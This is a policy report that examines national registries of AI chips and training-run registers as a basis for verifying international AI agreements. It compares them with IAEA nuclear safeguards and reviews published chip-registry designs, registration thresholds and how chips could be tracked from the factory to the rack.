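# National registries of AI chips and training runs as a basis for international verification

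## What a national registry of AI chips and training runs is, and why inspectors would need one

A national registry of AI chips is an official record of the specialised processors in a country that companies and governments use to train and run AI, including who owns the chips and where they are. A register of training runs is a record of the large computations that produce AI models. Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit or supervise the most powerful AI systems. Most of the proposals call for such records, because each party would want proof that the others were keeping to the limits. No such agreement is in force.

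Suppose an inspector from an international body visits a data centre to check compliance with an AI agreement. She counts 50,000 chips, which matches the operator's records, and finds that all their computations are permitted. She can report that this data centre complies, but not that the country does, because another 50,000 chips could be running in a warehouse three hundred kilometres away. She could not rule that out by inspecting this building for longer. To assess the whole country, she needs a list of all its chips and some reason to believe the list.

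A second hall of 50,000 chips would be easy to overlook, because it would hold only about a quarter of one per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million such chips by the research group Epoch AI.

### Chips, operations and training runs

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed for the calculations used to train and run AI. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. The boundary of the category is unclear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Its definition includes hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be used for it, and it acknowledges that no clear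 line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The treaty's duties therefore depend on the total capacity of a group of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a narrower definition that excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, but they leave open whether those could also be used to break an agreement.

This report uses two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the size of a computation by counting its individual arithmetic steps. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of hardware. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. An H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers.

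Proposals add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. Comparing raw speeds would be misleading, because chips process short numbers faster than long ones and a manufacturer can advertise whichever figure looks best. Scher and colleagues therefore multiply speed by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000, so it counts as roughly one H100-equivalent even though its advertised speed is about twice as high. The measure leaves out memory, which also matters for training, so the draft adds a separate memory limit.

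A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The term covers the long first stage on large datasets and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Writing a better prompt for a finished model does not count, because it doesn't change the weights.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any above 10²². The missing 50,000 chips, counted as H100s, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours at full rated speed, or in about eleven hours at half speed, which is a more realistic guess for training. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed, which is why the draft leaves groups of up to sixteen unmonitored. Other proposals set the ban as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, which the missing chips would need nearly eight months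 to reach at full speed. How small a cluster a registry has to cover depends heavily on where negotiators set the limit.

### Why proposals count chips

AI development needs computing power, data, code, electricity and skilled people, and an agreement could in principle track any of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists and not a UN position, gives five reasons to prefer computing power. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large installations are easy to spot. Governments can withhold chips from a buyer more easily than data, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Computing capacity can be measured. Finally, few companies make or own the hardware.

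*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet formally peer reviewed, also settles on chips as the thing to count, by ruling out the alternatives. Data and algorithms are so physically small that inspectors would have to search very intrusively to account for them. Electricity is easier to meter, but it has too many other uses. Counting people would be a poor substitute because the same engineers can train a permitted model one month and a forbidden one the next. Baker and colleagues still want inspectors to interview staff and protect whistleblowers, as a check on the chip accounting, but they call the effectiveness of both unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

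These arguments depend mainly on the concentration of the chip industry. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips require, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory inside them, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the sole maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An official at one of these few plants can record a new chip's serial number before the chip has an owner who might hide it. A state could not easily bypass these plants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, given its size and complexity. Recording chips at the factory would not, however, account for the millions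 that have already left.

The case for tracking chips also weakens with time. Better algorithms reach a given capability with less computation, and new methods of training over slow connections let scattered chips work as one cluster. Both trends mean that a registry would have to include smaller installations. A more immediate problem is that developers can rent capacity in another country, as the UN board's brief points out, so a state could keep a perfect list of its own chips while its companies trained their models elsewhere.

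### Two registers

Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips were used for as well as where they are. The chip registry lists hardware, which stays registered for years, while the training-run register records each run, with who trained the model, on which chips, and with how much computation. Baker and colleagues' scheme also uses both kinds of record, requiring organisations with large clusters to declare what they own and what they used it for.

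An inspector needs both the chip registry and the training-run register. With only the chip registry, she would know about the second hall and could visit it, but she would not know what either hall was computing last March. The training-run register alone would give her a list of runs, but she couldn't tell whether it was complete, because someone could train an unreported model on unregistered chips.

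With records of both chips and training runs, an inspector can compare an owner's computing capacity with the training it has declared. Fifty thousand H100s running at half speed for ninety days perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the owner's declared training runs for that period total 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three-quarters of the capacity is unaccounted for. The chips may have been answering users' questions, simulating the weather or standing idle. They may also have been used for an undeclared training run, and a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would need less than a hundredth of the unaccounted capacity. A register that covers only training therefore leaves plenty of unexplained capacity in which to hide a run. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want owners to declare all large-scale use, including inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI.

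States would find a registry of chips much easier to share than a registry of training runs. A chip registry would reveal the location and size of data centres, which an enemy could use for targeting, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A full declaration of training runs would include model weights and training code, which are the most valuable things an AI company has.

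### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is what a state formally reports to the other parties or to an international body. It can be incorrect, because something in it is false, or incomplete, because it omits something the state had a duty to include. The inspector in the data centre confirmed that one entry was correct but did not learn whether the declaration was complete. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards. For some states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concludes only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, while for others, which allow it wider access, it concludes that all nuclear material did.

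Each register can be incorrect or incomplete:

| | Incorrect | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | The entry for a hall gives 50,000 chips, but the owner has moved 5,000 of them out | A second hall with 50,000 chips has no entry |
| Training-run register | The entry for a run gives 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the run took 3 × 10²⁴ | A company trained a large model and reported nothing |

Correctness is much easier to test than completeness. An inspector can pick entries at random, visit the sites and count the chips. She cannot sample missing entries, so to test completeness she needs evidence from outside the register, such as factory sales figures, electricity records, satellite images or a report from a worried employee. Even a thorough search that finds nothing leaves some doubt.

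A register can also be correct and complete but record a violation, so somebody still has to check the entries against the rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that openly declares a deployment that lacks the required approval and hopes nobody notices.

They argue, too, that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that means to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. Suppose inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false entry for a training run and a 20 per cent chance of finding an unlisted data centre. The state would build the data centre, and its risk of exposure would be about 20 per cent however good the audits of training runs became. (The rule is approximate: a state might also combine several small violations of different kinds, each below the level that inspectors look for.)

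### Three tasks, and where the registers fit

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide enforcement into three tasks, building on a similar grouping by Scher and colleagues. Governments must bring new chips under control as they leave the factory, find existing chips, and stop misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor.

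Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight existing proposals by the task each serves. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how owners use their computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten place both measures under the control of new chips, which seems too narrow. They also say that most existing chips would come under control through declarations a state makes when it joins, and those declarations would be the first entries in the state's chip registry. The training-run register belongs mainly under the prevention of misuse, where they list audits of declared training runs. In these audits, inspectors repeat part of a computation or check a cryptographic proof of it, and they need a record of what was declared.

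Inspectors can't use either register to find a chip that its owner hides. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as the limits on computation are lowered. Facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and above are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody tries to conceal them. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 would stay hidden, and the inspector's second hall is in that range. The 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may well do better. If new chips were reliably tracked, inspectors would at least only have to search for hardware made before the agreement.

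Their analysis assumes that governments carry out all these measures properly. It does not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This omission matters for a national registry because the government under inspection compiles it.

According to the precondition claim, international verification cannot work until each state has its own registers and a national authority that can compel and check entries, because inspectors would otherwise have nothing to test. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* makes a similar point about nuclear material, that completeness cannot be achieved without "a high level of co-operation with the State". The claim is disputed. Baker and colleagues consider declaring individual chips helpful but "not strictly necessary", and some of the methods they describe, especially national intelligence, need little from the state under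 inspection.

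## What nuclear safeguards require a state to do before inspectors arrive

Nuclear safeguards already work roughly as the precondition claim describes. They are the measures the IAEA uses to check that states do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every party without nuclear weapons must accept them on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state first counts its own material, and IAEA inspectors then test its figures.

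### The state's own accounts

The rules are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Nearly 50 states helped draft it, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). The text is not binding by itself, but negotiators base each state's agreement with the IAEA on it.

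Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to set up and maintain a system to account for and control its nuclear material, known as the SSAC. Under the same paragraph, the state produces findings and the IAEA verifies them, partly with its own measurements. Paragraph 31 adds that the IAEA must make full use of the state's system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily. According to an IAEA article, the original idea was that a national organisation would lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible. INFCIRC/153 doesn't prescribe the kind of organisation, and the IAEA now simply calls it the "State or regional authority".

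An SSAC must have a way to measure what each plant receives, produces, ships and loses, and an estimate of how far off those measurements may be. It also needs a procedure for cases where the sender and receiver of a shipment report different weights, rules for taking a physical count, and a check that plants are following the accounting procedures. Plants must keep the records for at least five years.

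The accounts divide the country's nuclear sites into material balance areas, which are spaces inside or outside a plant where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and count what is there when necessary. A plant may form one area or several. If one step of a process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a special area around that step. AI companies would probably want the same option for their data centres.

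Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state sends an initial report on all the material that the agreement covers. The IAEA builds its own inventory from this report and may send inspectors to check it. Afterwards the state reports on each material balance area in three documents:

| Report | Contents | When the state sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Each receipt, shipment, loss or other change, by batch | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened |
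| Physical inventory listing | Every batch that staff found in the physical count | Attached to the material balance report |
| Material balance report | The opening count, the changes since, the closing count and any difference | Within 30 days of the physical count |

The state must also give notice of larger exports, normally two weeks before the material is packed, and report without delay if it suspects an unusual loss. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state a statement of what each area should contain, based on the state's reports. Clerical mistakes therefore have a fair chance of being found before an inspector visits.

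### Balancing the books

The central calculation is short:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added since, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. PB + X − Y gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

A hypothetical plutonium plant held 500 kilograms at its last count. It has since received 800 kilograms and shipped 790, so its books show 510. Staff count again and find 507. The 3-kilogram difference is the material unaccounted for.

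The three-kilogram shortfall may be a real loss, or it may come from imperfect measurement. Plutonium in powders and solutions sticks to pipes and filters, and every scale and laboratory analysis has some error. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard error of 1 kilogram. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined error is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 kilograms. If the authority sets its alarm at three times that error, or 6 kilograms, a 3-kilogram shortfall would not trigger an investigation of possible theft. A plant with nothing missing would set off the alarm by chance about once in 700 counts.

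INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state the material unaccounted for in each area, along with the limits of accuracy, but it sets no general alarm level. A technical annex, negotiated between the state and the IAEA, sets the size of loss that the state must report specially.

Measurement error can hide a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the quantity at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. In the invented plant, the theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about five times in six, but the theft of 4 kilograms would do so only about one time in six. In a plant ten times as large, with proportionally larger errors, the alarm threshold would be 60 kilograms, and the balance would almost never reveal the loss of 8. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with seals and cameras. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according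 to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### National and shared systems

The United States keeps its nuclear material accounts in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, or NMMSS. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, runs the system with support from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which acts on behalf of the commercial plants it licenses. *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, describes how the system works. Anyone who holds accountable nuclear material reports inventories and transactions in standard codes. Software checks each submission for format and coding errors, then an analyst reviews it by hand and calls the site about any discrepancies. The analysts also periodically reconcile each site's records with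 its physical count.

NMMSS processes more than half a million records a year and generates nearly ten thousand reports. Some sites still send electronic copies of paper forms, which analysts may have to retype, and nobody has rebuilt the underlying software platform for some time. Rubenstone and colleagues are equally concerned that the generation of accountants who know the sites and their histories is retiring.

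The United States began accounting for nuclear material under the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, before the IAEA existed, because the material was scarce and very expensive. Officials still use the data to protect the material, decide who gets it, value it as a government asset and meet commitments to other countries. Begley, Magleby and colleagues (2024), in *Interfaces between Nuclear Security and State Systems of Accounting and control*, add that NMMSS tracks American material abroad, including declared transfers from one foreign country to another. A chip registry would also need to track chips that changed hands after export.

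Very little American nuclear material is under IAEA inspection. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States offers a list of eligible facilities. From that list, the IAEA has selected four commercial sites for limited safeguards and one government site for full safeguards. Carlson and colleagues note that nuclear-weapon states may withdraw facilities from such arrangements at will, and that the IAEA has usually cut these inspections first when money was short. China is also a nuclear-weapon state. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement, have therefore never had to open a complete set of nuclear accounts to international inspectors.

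Several states can also share one system. In the European Union, plant operators report to the European Commission under the Euratom treaty, and the Commission's own inspectors check them before and alongside the IAEA. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret enrichment projects, created a joint agency called ABACC in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, while the IAEA keeps the right to reach its own conclusions. ABACC is an attractive precedent for rivals who distrust each other's records, but Argentina and Brazil had already returned to civilian rule and begun to repair their relations when they created it. Its methods are unlikely to produce that goodwill where it is absent.

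### What the accounts left out in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly confirmed the material it had declared, chiefly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq's declaration was almost entirely correct, but it left out a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Inspectors discovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings to which inspectors did not have routine access.

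The designers of safeguards had known about this gap. Carlson and colleagues explain that the IAEA expected a cheating state to move material between declared and secret plants, so it looked for anomalies at the declared ones. It recognised that a state might run a wholly separate programme, but thought inspectors had no means of detecting one. Governments would not accept what one contemporary called "a kind of international police organization", with inspectors roaming the country. The IAEA expected other states to pass on anything their intelligence services found.

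INFCIRC/153 allowed special inspections at undeclared locations, but only after consultation with the state and normally with its agreement. The IAEA also needed a reason to suspect a particular place before it could ask for an inspection, and well-kept accounts at declared sites provided no such reason.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which a state accepts on top of its existing safeguards agreement. Besides nuclear material, the state must then declare its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal enrichment because it leaves particles that are hard to clean away.

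The IAEA also came to rely more on outside information. Its analysts now compare a state's reports with what inspectors collect and with sources such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). One database gathers public material automatically and refreshes twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard each entry by hand.

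Both sides of the dispute over national registers can cite Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Decades of declarations and inspections missed it, and it took a war and the Security Council's powers to expose it. But the IAEA responded by demanding longer declarations from states, because inspectors who know what a state claims to have can recognise something undeclared. An AI agreement based on this lesson would probably require states to declare server factories and large data-centre buildings from the start, as well as the chips inside them.

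### States that cannot or will not keep accounts

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and its results have come slowly. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion", which also covers undeclared material, for 75 states. It was still evaluating another 63 states with the necessary agreements. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, so well under half have the broader conclusion.

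Many countries with little or no nuclear material signed a "small quantities protocol", which in its original form suspended most of their duties to report to the IAEA and to receive inspectors. The IAEA's board tightened the standard text in 2005. Twenty years later, the IAEA announced that it could no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for states that had kept the old version. It has too little to check in these states, which does not imply that they are suspected of anything.

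Iran, by contrast, has a capable nuclear authority but has stopped cooperating. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that it could not rule out the diversion of declared material without Iran's declarations and reports on facilities affected by military attacks, and access to verify them (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The European Union says that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian sites. The agency's years of earlier records for that material did not make up for the lack of current reports and access.

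Where a state is willing but its system is weak, INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA adjust how hard it looks. Its criteria for planning inspections include the promptness of reports, their agreement with the inspectors' own measurements, and the independence of the accounting system from the plants' operators. A good record can bring lighter inspection. The United Arab Emirates has received the broader conclusion four years running, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, and this lets the IAEA streamline its checks there. (The praise for the country's regulator in that article comes from the regulator's own director-general.)

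The IAEA also trains national staff. In 2020 it launched COMPASS, a programme that tailors help to each state's authority and accounting system. The IAEA began a new cycle in 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, and Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the first regular cycle was complete. An AI agreement with wide membership would probably need a similar programme, since many governments have never had to account for specialised hardware.

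### How far the comparison holds for chips

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools, both for computing hardware and for model development. She considered how technically difficult each counterpart would be, what institutions it would need, who would want it and how soon it could start. Her counterpart to the physical inventory listing is a "hardware inventory report", in which a developer or data-centre operator would confidentially list its chips and the surrounding processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment.

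Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its present feasibility low because no existing international body could compel companies to report. She gives a high rating to a public database of news and other open information about AI, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting by developers a middling rating because it depends on their goodwill.

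Krawec's low rating has little to do with the difficulty of listing hardware. She imagines companies reporting directly to an international organisation, whereas under INFCIRC/153 operators report to their state, which reports to the IAEA. A government can order companies on its territory to list their chips before any treaty exists, much as the United States accounted for its uranium before the IAEA existed. The obstacle she identifies would delay international reporting but need not delay a national registry.

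Chips should in one respect be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that staff can count. Plutonium powder can get stuck in pipes, but if the books list 50,000 chips and the racks hold 49,990, then ten are missing or somebody has made a mistake. Nuclear safeguards already benefit from countable items at reactors, where the fuel comes in assemblies. INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspection at 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor or sealed store. For a larger plant that processes plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is at least 450. Part of the gap reflects how readily such material could be used in a weapon, but loose material is also harder to verify.

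However, inspectors can learn much less from a complete count of chips than from a complete count of plutonium. To make a bomb from reactor fuel, somebody has to take the fuel out of the reactor. Carlson and colleagues write that inspectors who find the fuel in place can conclude that nobody has diverted it. But somebody can use an AI chip to train a forbidden model while the chip stays in its rack. The reactor is a closer parallel to the chip than the fuel is, because an operator can misuse it without moving the declared fuel, by placing undeclared uranium around the core to make plutonium. Even then, the operator has to keep the plutonium somewhere, whereas a forbidden training run produces only a file.

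Material accounting does not work for files such as model weights. The material balance equation can reveal a theft of uranium or plutonium because the theft leaves a shortfall, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A register can record how a model was made, but no balance will show how many copies exist.

The threshold for AI is also less stable. The amount of plutonium a bomb requires depends largely on physics, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades. Improving algorithms could make an AI threshold too high within a few years.

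One piece of legal wording from nuclear safeguards transfers well to AI. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors aim to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson and colleagues stress that the IAEA therefore doesn't have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise require an owner to explain why a large amount of computing capacity is unaccounted for, without inspectors first having to prove that a forbidden training run took place.

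*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear model more broadly. Its main argument is that AI is less excludable than nuclear material, meaning that it is harder to keep others from getting it. A chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few can obtain, and the commentary calls the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel for such material. AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. The commentary adds that better algorithms and the ease of copying a finished model also make AI harder to restrict.

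Supporters of controls on computing power reply that the supply chain is concentrated enough to regulate. The commentary agrees that it is concentrated but calls this temporary. The supporters seem to have the stronger argument for the next few years, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. The commentary may well be right over a longer period.

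Its argument also applies more to denying chips to outsiders than to counting the chips that members hold. A cartel fails once outsiders can make the product. If an agreement included China, a registry could record chips made in China as easily as chips made in Taiwan, provided that China reported them and inspectors could check the factory. Smuggling does threaten a registry, though, because chips that have already passed through several unrecorded sales may be missing from even an honest state's first declaration.

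## How a chip registry works

A chip registry works much like a motor vehicle register. Each chip has an entry under a unique number, and someone has to update the entry whenever the chip changes hands, moves or stops working. Researchers have published several designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical controls on chips, rates a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because so few factories make advanced chips.

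### Six designs

Some of the designs come from work on American export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a registry of exported chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would run it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes a duty to notify BIS of large transfers, a leaner measure that BIS could introduce with its existing budget and powers. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) expects an American scheme to combine registration by manufacturers with reports of later transfers.

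Other designs are meant for overseeing AI itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners from which inspectors can pick chips at random. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes an international ledger of chip transfers that auditors could search for signs of diversion. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals mainly with chip clusters and sets the most deadlines.

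| Design | Chips covered | Who reports | What triggers an entry, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Specialised data-centre chips, perhaps without those that individuals buy | Factories and each later holder | Production, arrival at the final owner, resale, damage |
| CNAS, 2023 | Exported chips under US controls, perhaps without purchases of eight or fewer | Exporters and owners | Export, resale, destruction, loss |
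| Sastry and colleagues | New top-end chips bound for AI supercomputers | Producers, sellers and resellers | Each transfer |
| Convergence Analysis | High-end chips | Two or three American vendors, then the parties to each transfer | Manufacture and transfer |
| CNAS, 2025 | Controlled items in lots of more than 100 | Whoever initiates the transaction | A change of owner or location with a foreign element, within a month |
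| Scher and colleagues | All chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and new chips from the factory onwards | Governments | First register within 120 days, updates at least every 90 days, 14 days' notice before a transfer |

Most of these designs record a chip only when an event such as an export triggers an entry. If an American company bought chips in 2022 and still runs them in Ohio, neither CNAS scheme would list them, because they never left the country. The schemes would miss many chips this way. CNAS cites a report that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023, mainly to American firms. The 120-day register of Scher and colleagues would include the chips in Ohio, because it starts with the chips each country already has. An international agreement needs this initial inventory, though export enforcement can work without one.

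### Which chips to include

A registry's scope determines how many people have to register. There are few manufacturers, and Nvidia and AMD together account for more than 95 per cent of high-end AI chip sales, according to Convergence Analysis. There are many more owners, and the number who must register depends on the smallest holding the registry covers.

Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Negotiators could choose a higher threshold, such as 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The table compares the largest cluster that would be exempt from registration under each. Its last column gives an upper bound on the number of registered clusters, assuming that the world's 20.2 million frontier chips each count as one H100 and are all in clusters just above the threshold.

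| Threshold | Size in H100s | Cost at mid-2025 prices | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed | Most clusters possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | 1.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | $3.2 million | 116 days | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,011 | $32 million | 12 days | 20,000 |

The real number of registrants would be far below these ceilings because a few companies own a large share of the chips. But the lowest threshold would cover university departments and medium-sized firms that the highest would exempt.

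The right registration threshold depends on the training limit. If an agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is too high, because an unregistered cluster just below it could break the ban in under a fortnight. If the ban starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster would need more than thirty years. The types of model covered also matter. According to CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), which concerns export controls, training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but a leading model for a single task, such as predicting protein sequences, takes only tens or hundreds. A government worried about specialised models therefore has to register owners of far fewer chips.

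Any registration threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it. Under the draft treaty, chips form one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on one job. The draft also forbids owners to break up clusters or rotate chips between sites to avoid registration. It doesn't require owners to register every loose chip, because Scher and colleagues decided that few would remain once governments had listed the clusters.

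CNAS's notification duty has a weaker threshold. It applies to transfers of more than 100 items under code 4A090 of the American control list, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips. A shipment of 800 chips would need no notification if a server with eight chips counts as one item, and the limit rises to 7,200 chips if a rack of 72 counts as one. Even a limit of 100 individual chips would miss many small deals. CNAS assumes in its smuggling model that a Chinese vendor sells on average between 17 and 1,000 controlled chips a month, so the smaller vendors would never need to place an order above the limit. The authority could close this gap by applying the limit to each buyer's total purchases over a year.

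Consumer graphics cards are the hardest category for a registry to handle. Shavit leaves them out because slower connections between them make them inefficient for the largest training runs. He also considers it unethical to police what people do on their own computers. However, CNAS warns that the line between data-centre and consumer chips is to some extent impossible to draw, and that developers can train specialised models on gaming cards at a reasonable cost. Including these cards would probably bring the number of registrants into the millions.

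This pressure would grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do a year from now what 48 can do today, and a registry would have to lower its threshold to about five chips to keep the same coverage. Their treaty restricts research on algorithms partly to prevent this.

### From the factory to the rack

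An AI chip starts as a die, one of several dozen rectangles of circuitry on a silicon wafer. At this stage the registry needs only a reliable count. Shavit thinks inspectors could get one fairly easily, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make circuits at 14 nanometres or below. He suggests, for example, continuous video monitoring of key machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have plants report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Scher and colleagues would also monitor the plants that make high-bandwidth memory, and would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring is impossible.

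Inspectors can also estimate the number of chips from memory shipments. If memory makers ship enough for a million chips and chip companies register only 900,000, the memory makers or the chip companies have to explain the difference.

A registry should get its chip counts from the factory as well as from the company that sells the chips. Otherwise, regulators may be unable to check the seller's claims. For example, companies that export Nvidia's H200 to China must certify that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American customers. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot check this without the factories' order books.

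Packaging plants then cut up the wafers, discard faulty dies and join the good ones to memory. These plants outnumber the factories that make the dies, so Shavit wants secure transport between them, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing. The registry would also need a record of the rejected dies. Otherwise a plant could report working dies as faulty and have them packaged elsewhere.

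Each finished chip needs its own number. Shavit relies on an unalterable number burned into the silicon. Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add a physical identifier cheaply without harming the chip, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would accept a purely digital one. A printed label is not enough because, according to CNAS, smugglers already relabel controlled chips as uncontrolled models. In CNAS's 2023 scheme, staff would read the chip's number with a plug-in scanner and check for tampering with a high-resolution camera.

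The draft treaty would require the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the links between them. To track a single chip, the authority would also need the chip's date and place of manufacture, its owner, the company that physically holds it, the server that contains it, its condition, and a dated history of every earlier entry.

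For chip sales, the designs differ most on when the sale must be reported. Under CNAS's 2025 proposal, whoever starts the transaction sends BIS a standard form within a month, so dealers could resell the chip twice before the first form is due. Under the draft treaty, the government gives at least 14 days' notice, an international technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. Advance notice may not be very burdensome for large orders, because a manufacturer usually knows about them long before delivery and could give notice while the chips are still in production.

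If only the seller reports a transfer, nobody confirms that the chips arrived. For transfers between countries, Scher and colleagues propose that both governments coordinate with the technical body on route, custody and receipt. The form should also require the names of the buyer's owners, because the authority learns very little from the name alone of a newly formed company in a third country. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment. It also mapped the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer.

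Next, a server builder installs the chip in a server, usually with others, and links its number to the server's. The data-centre operator then reports which building and rack the server is in. Under the draft treaty, monitoring runs from the factory until the chip is installed in a declared cluster, so a chip in a warehouse or on a ship should always have a named holder.

### Resale, repair and destruction

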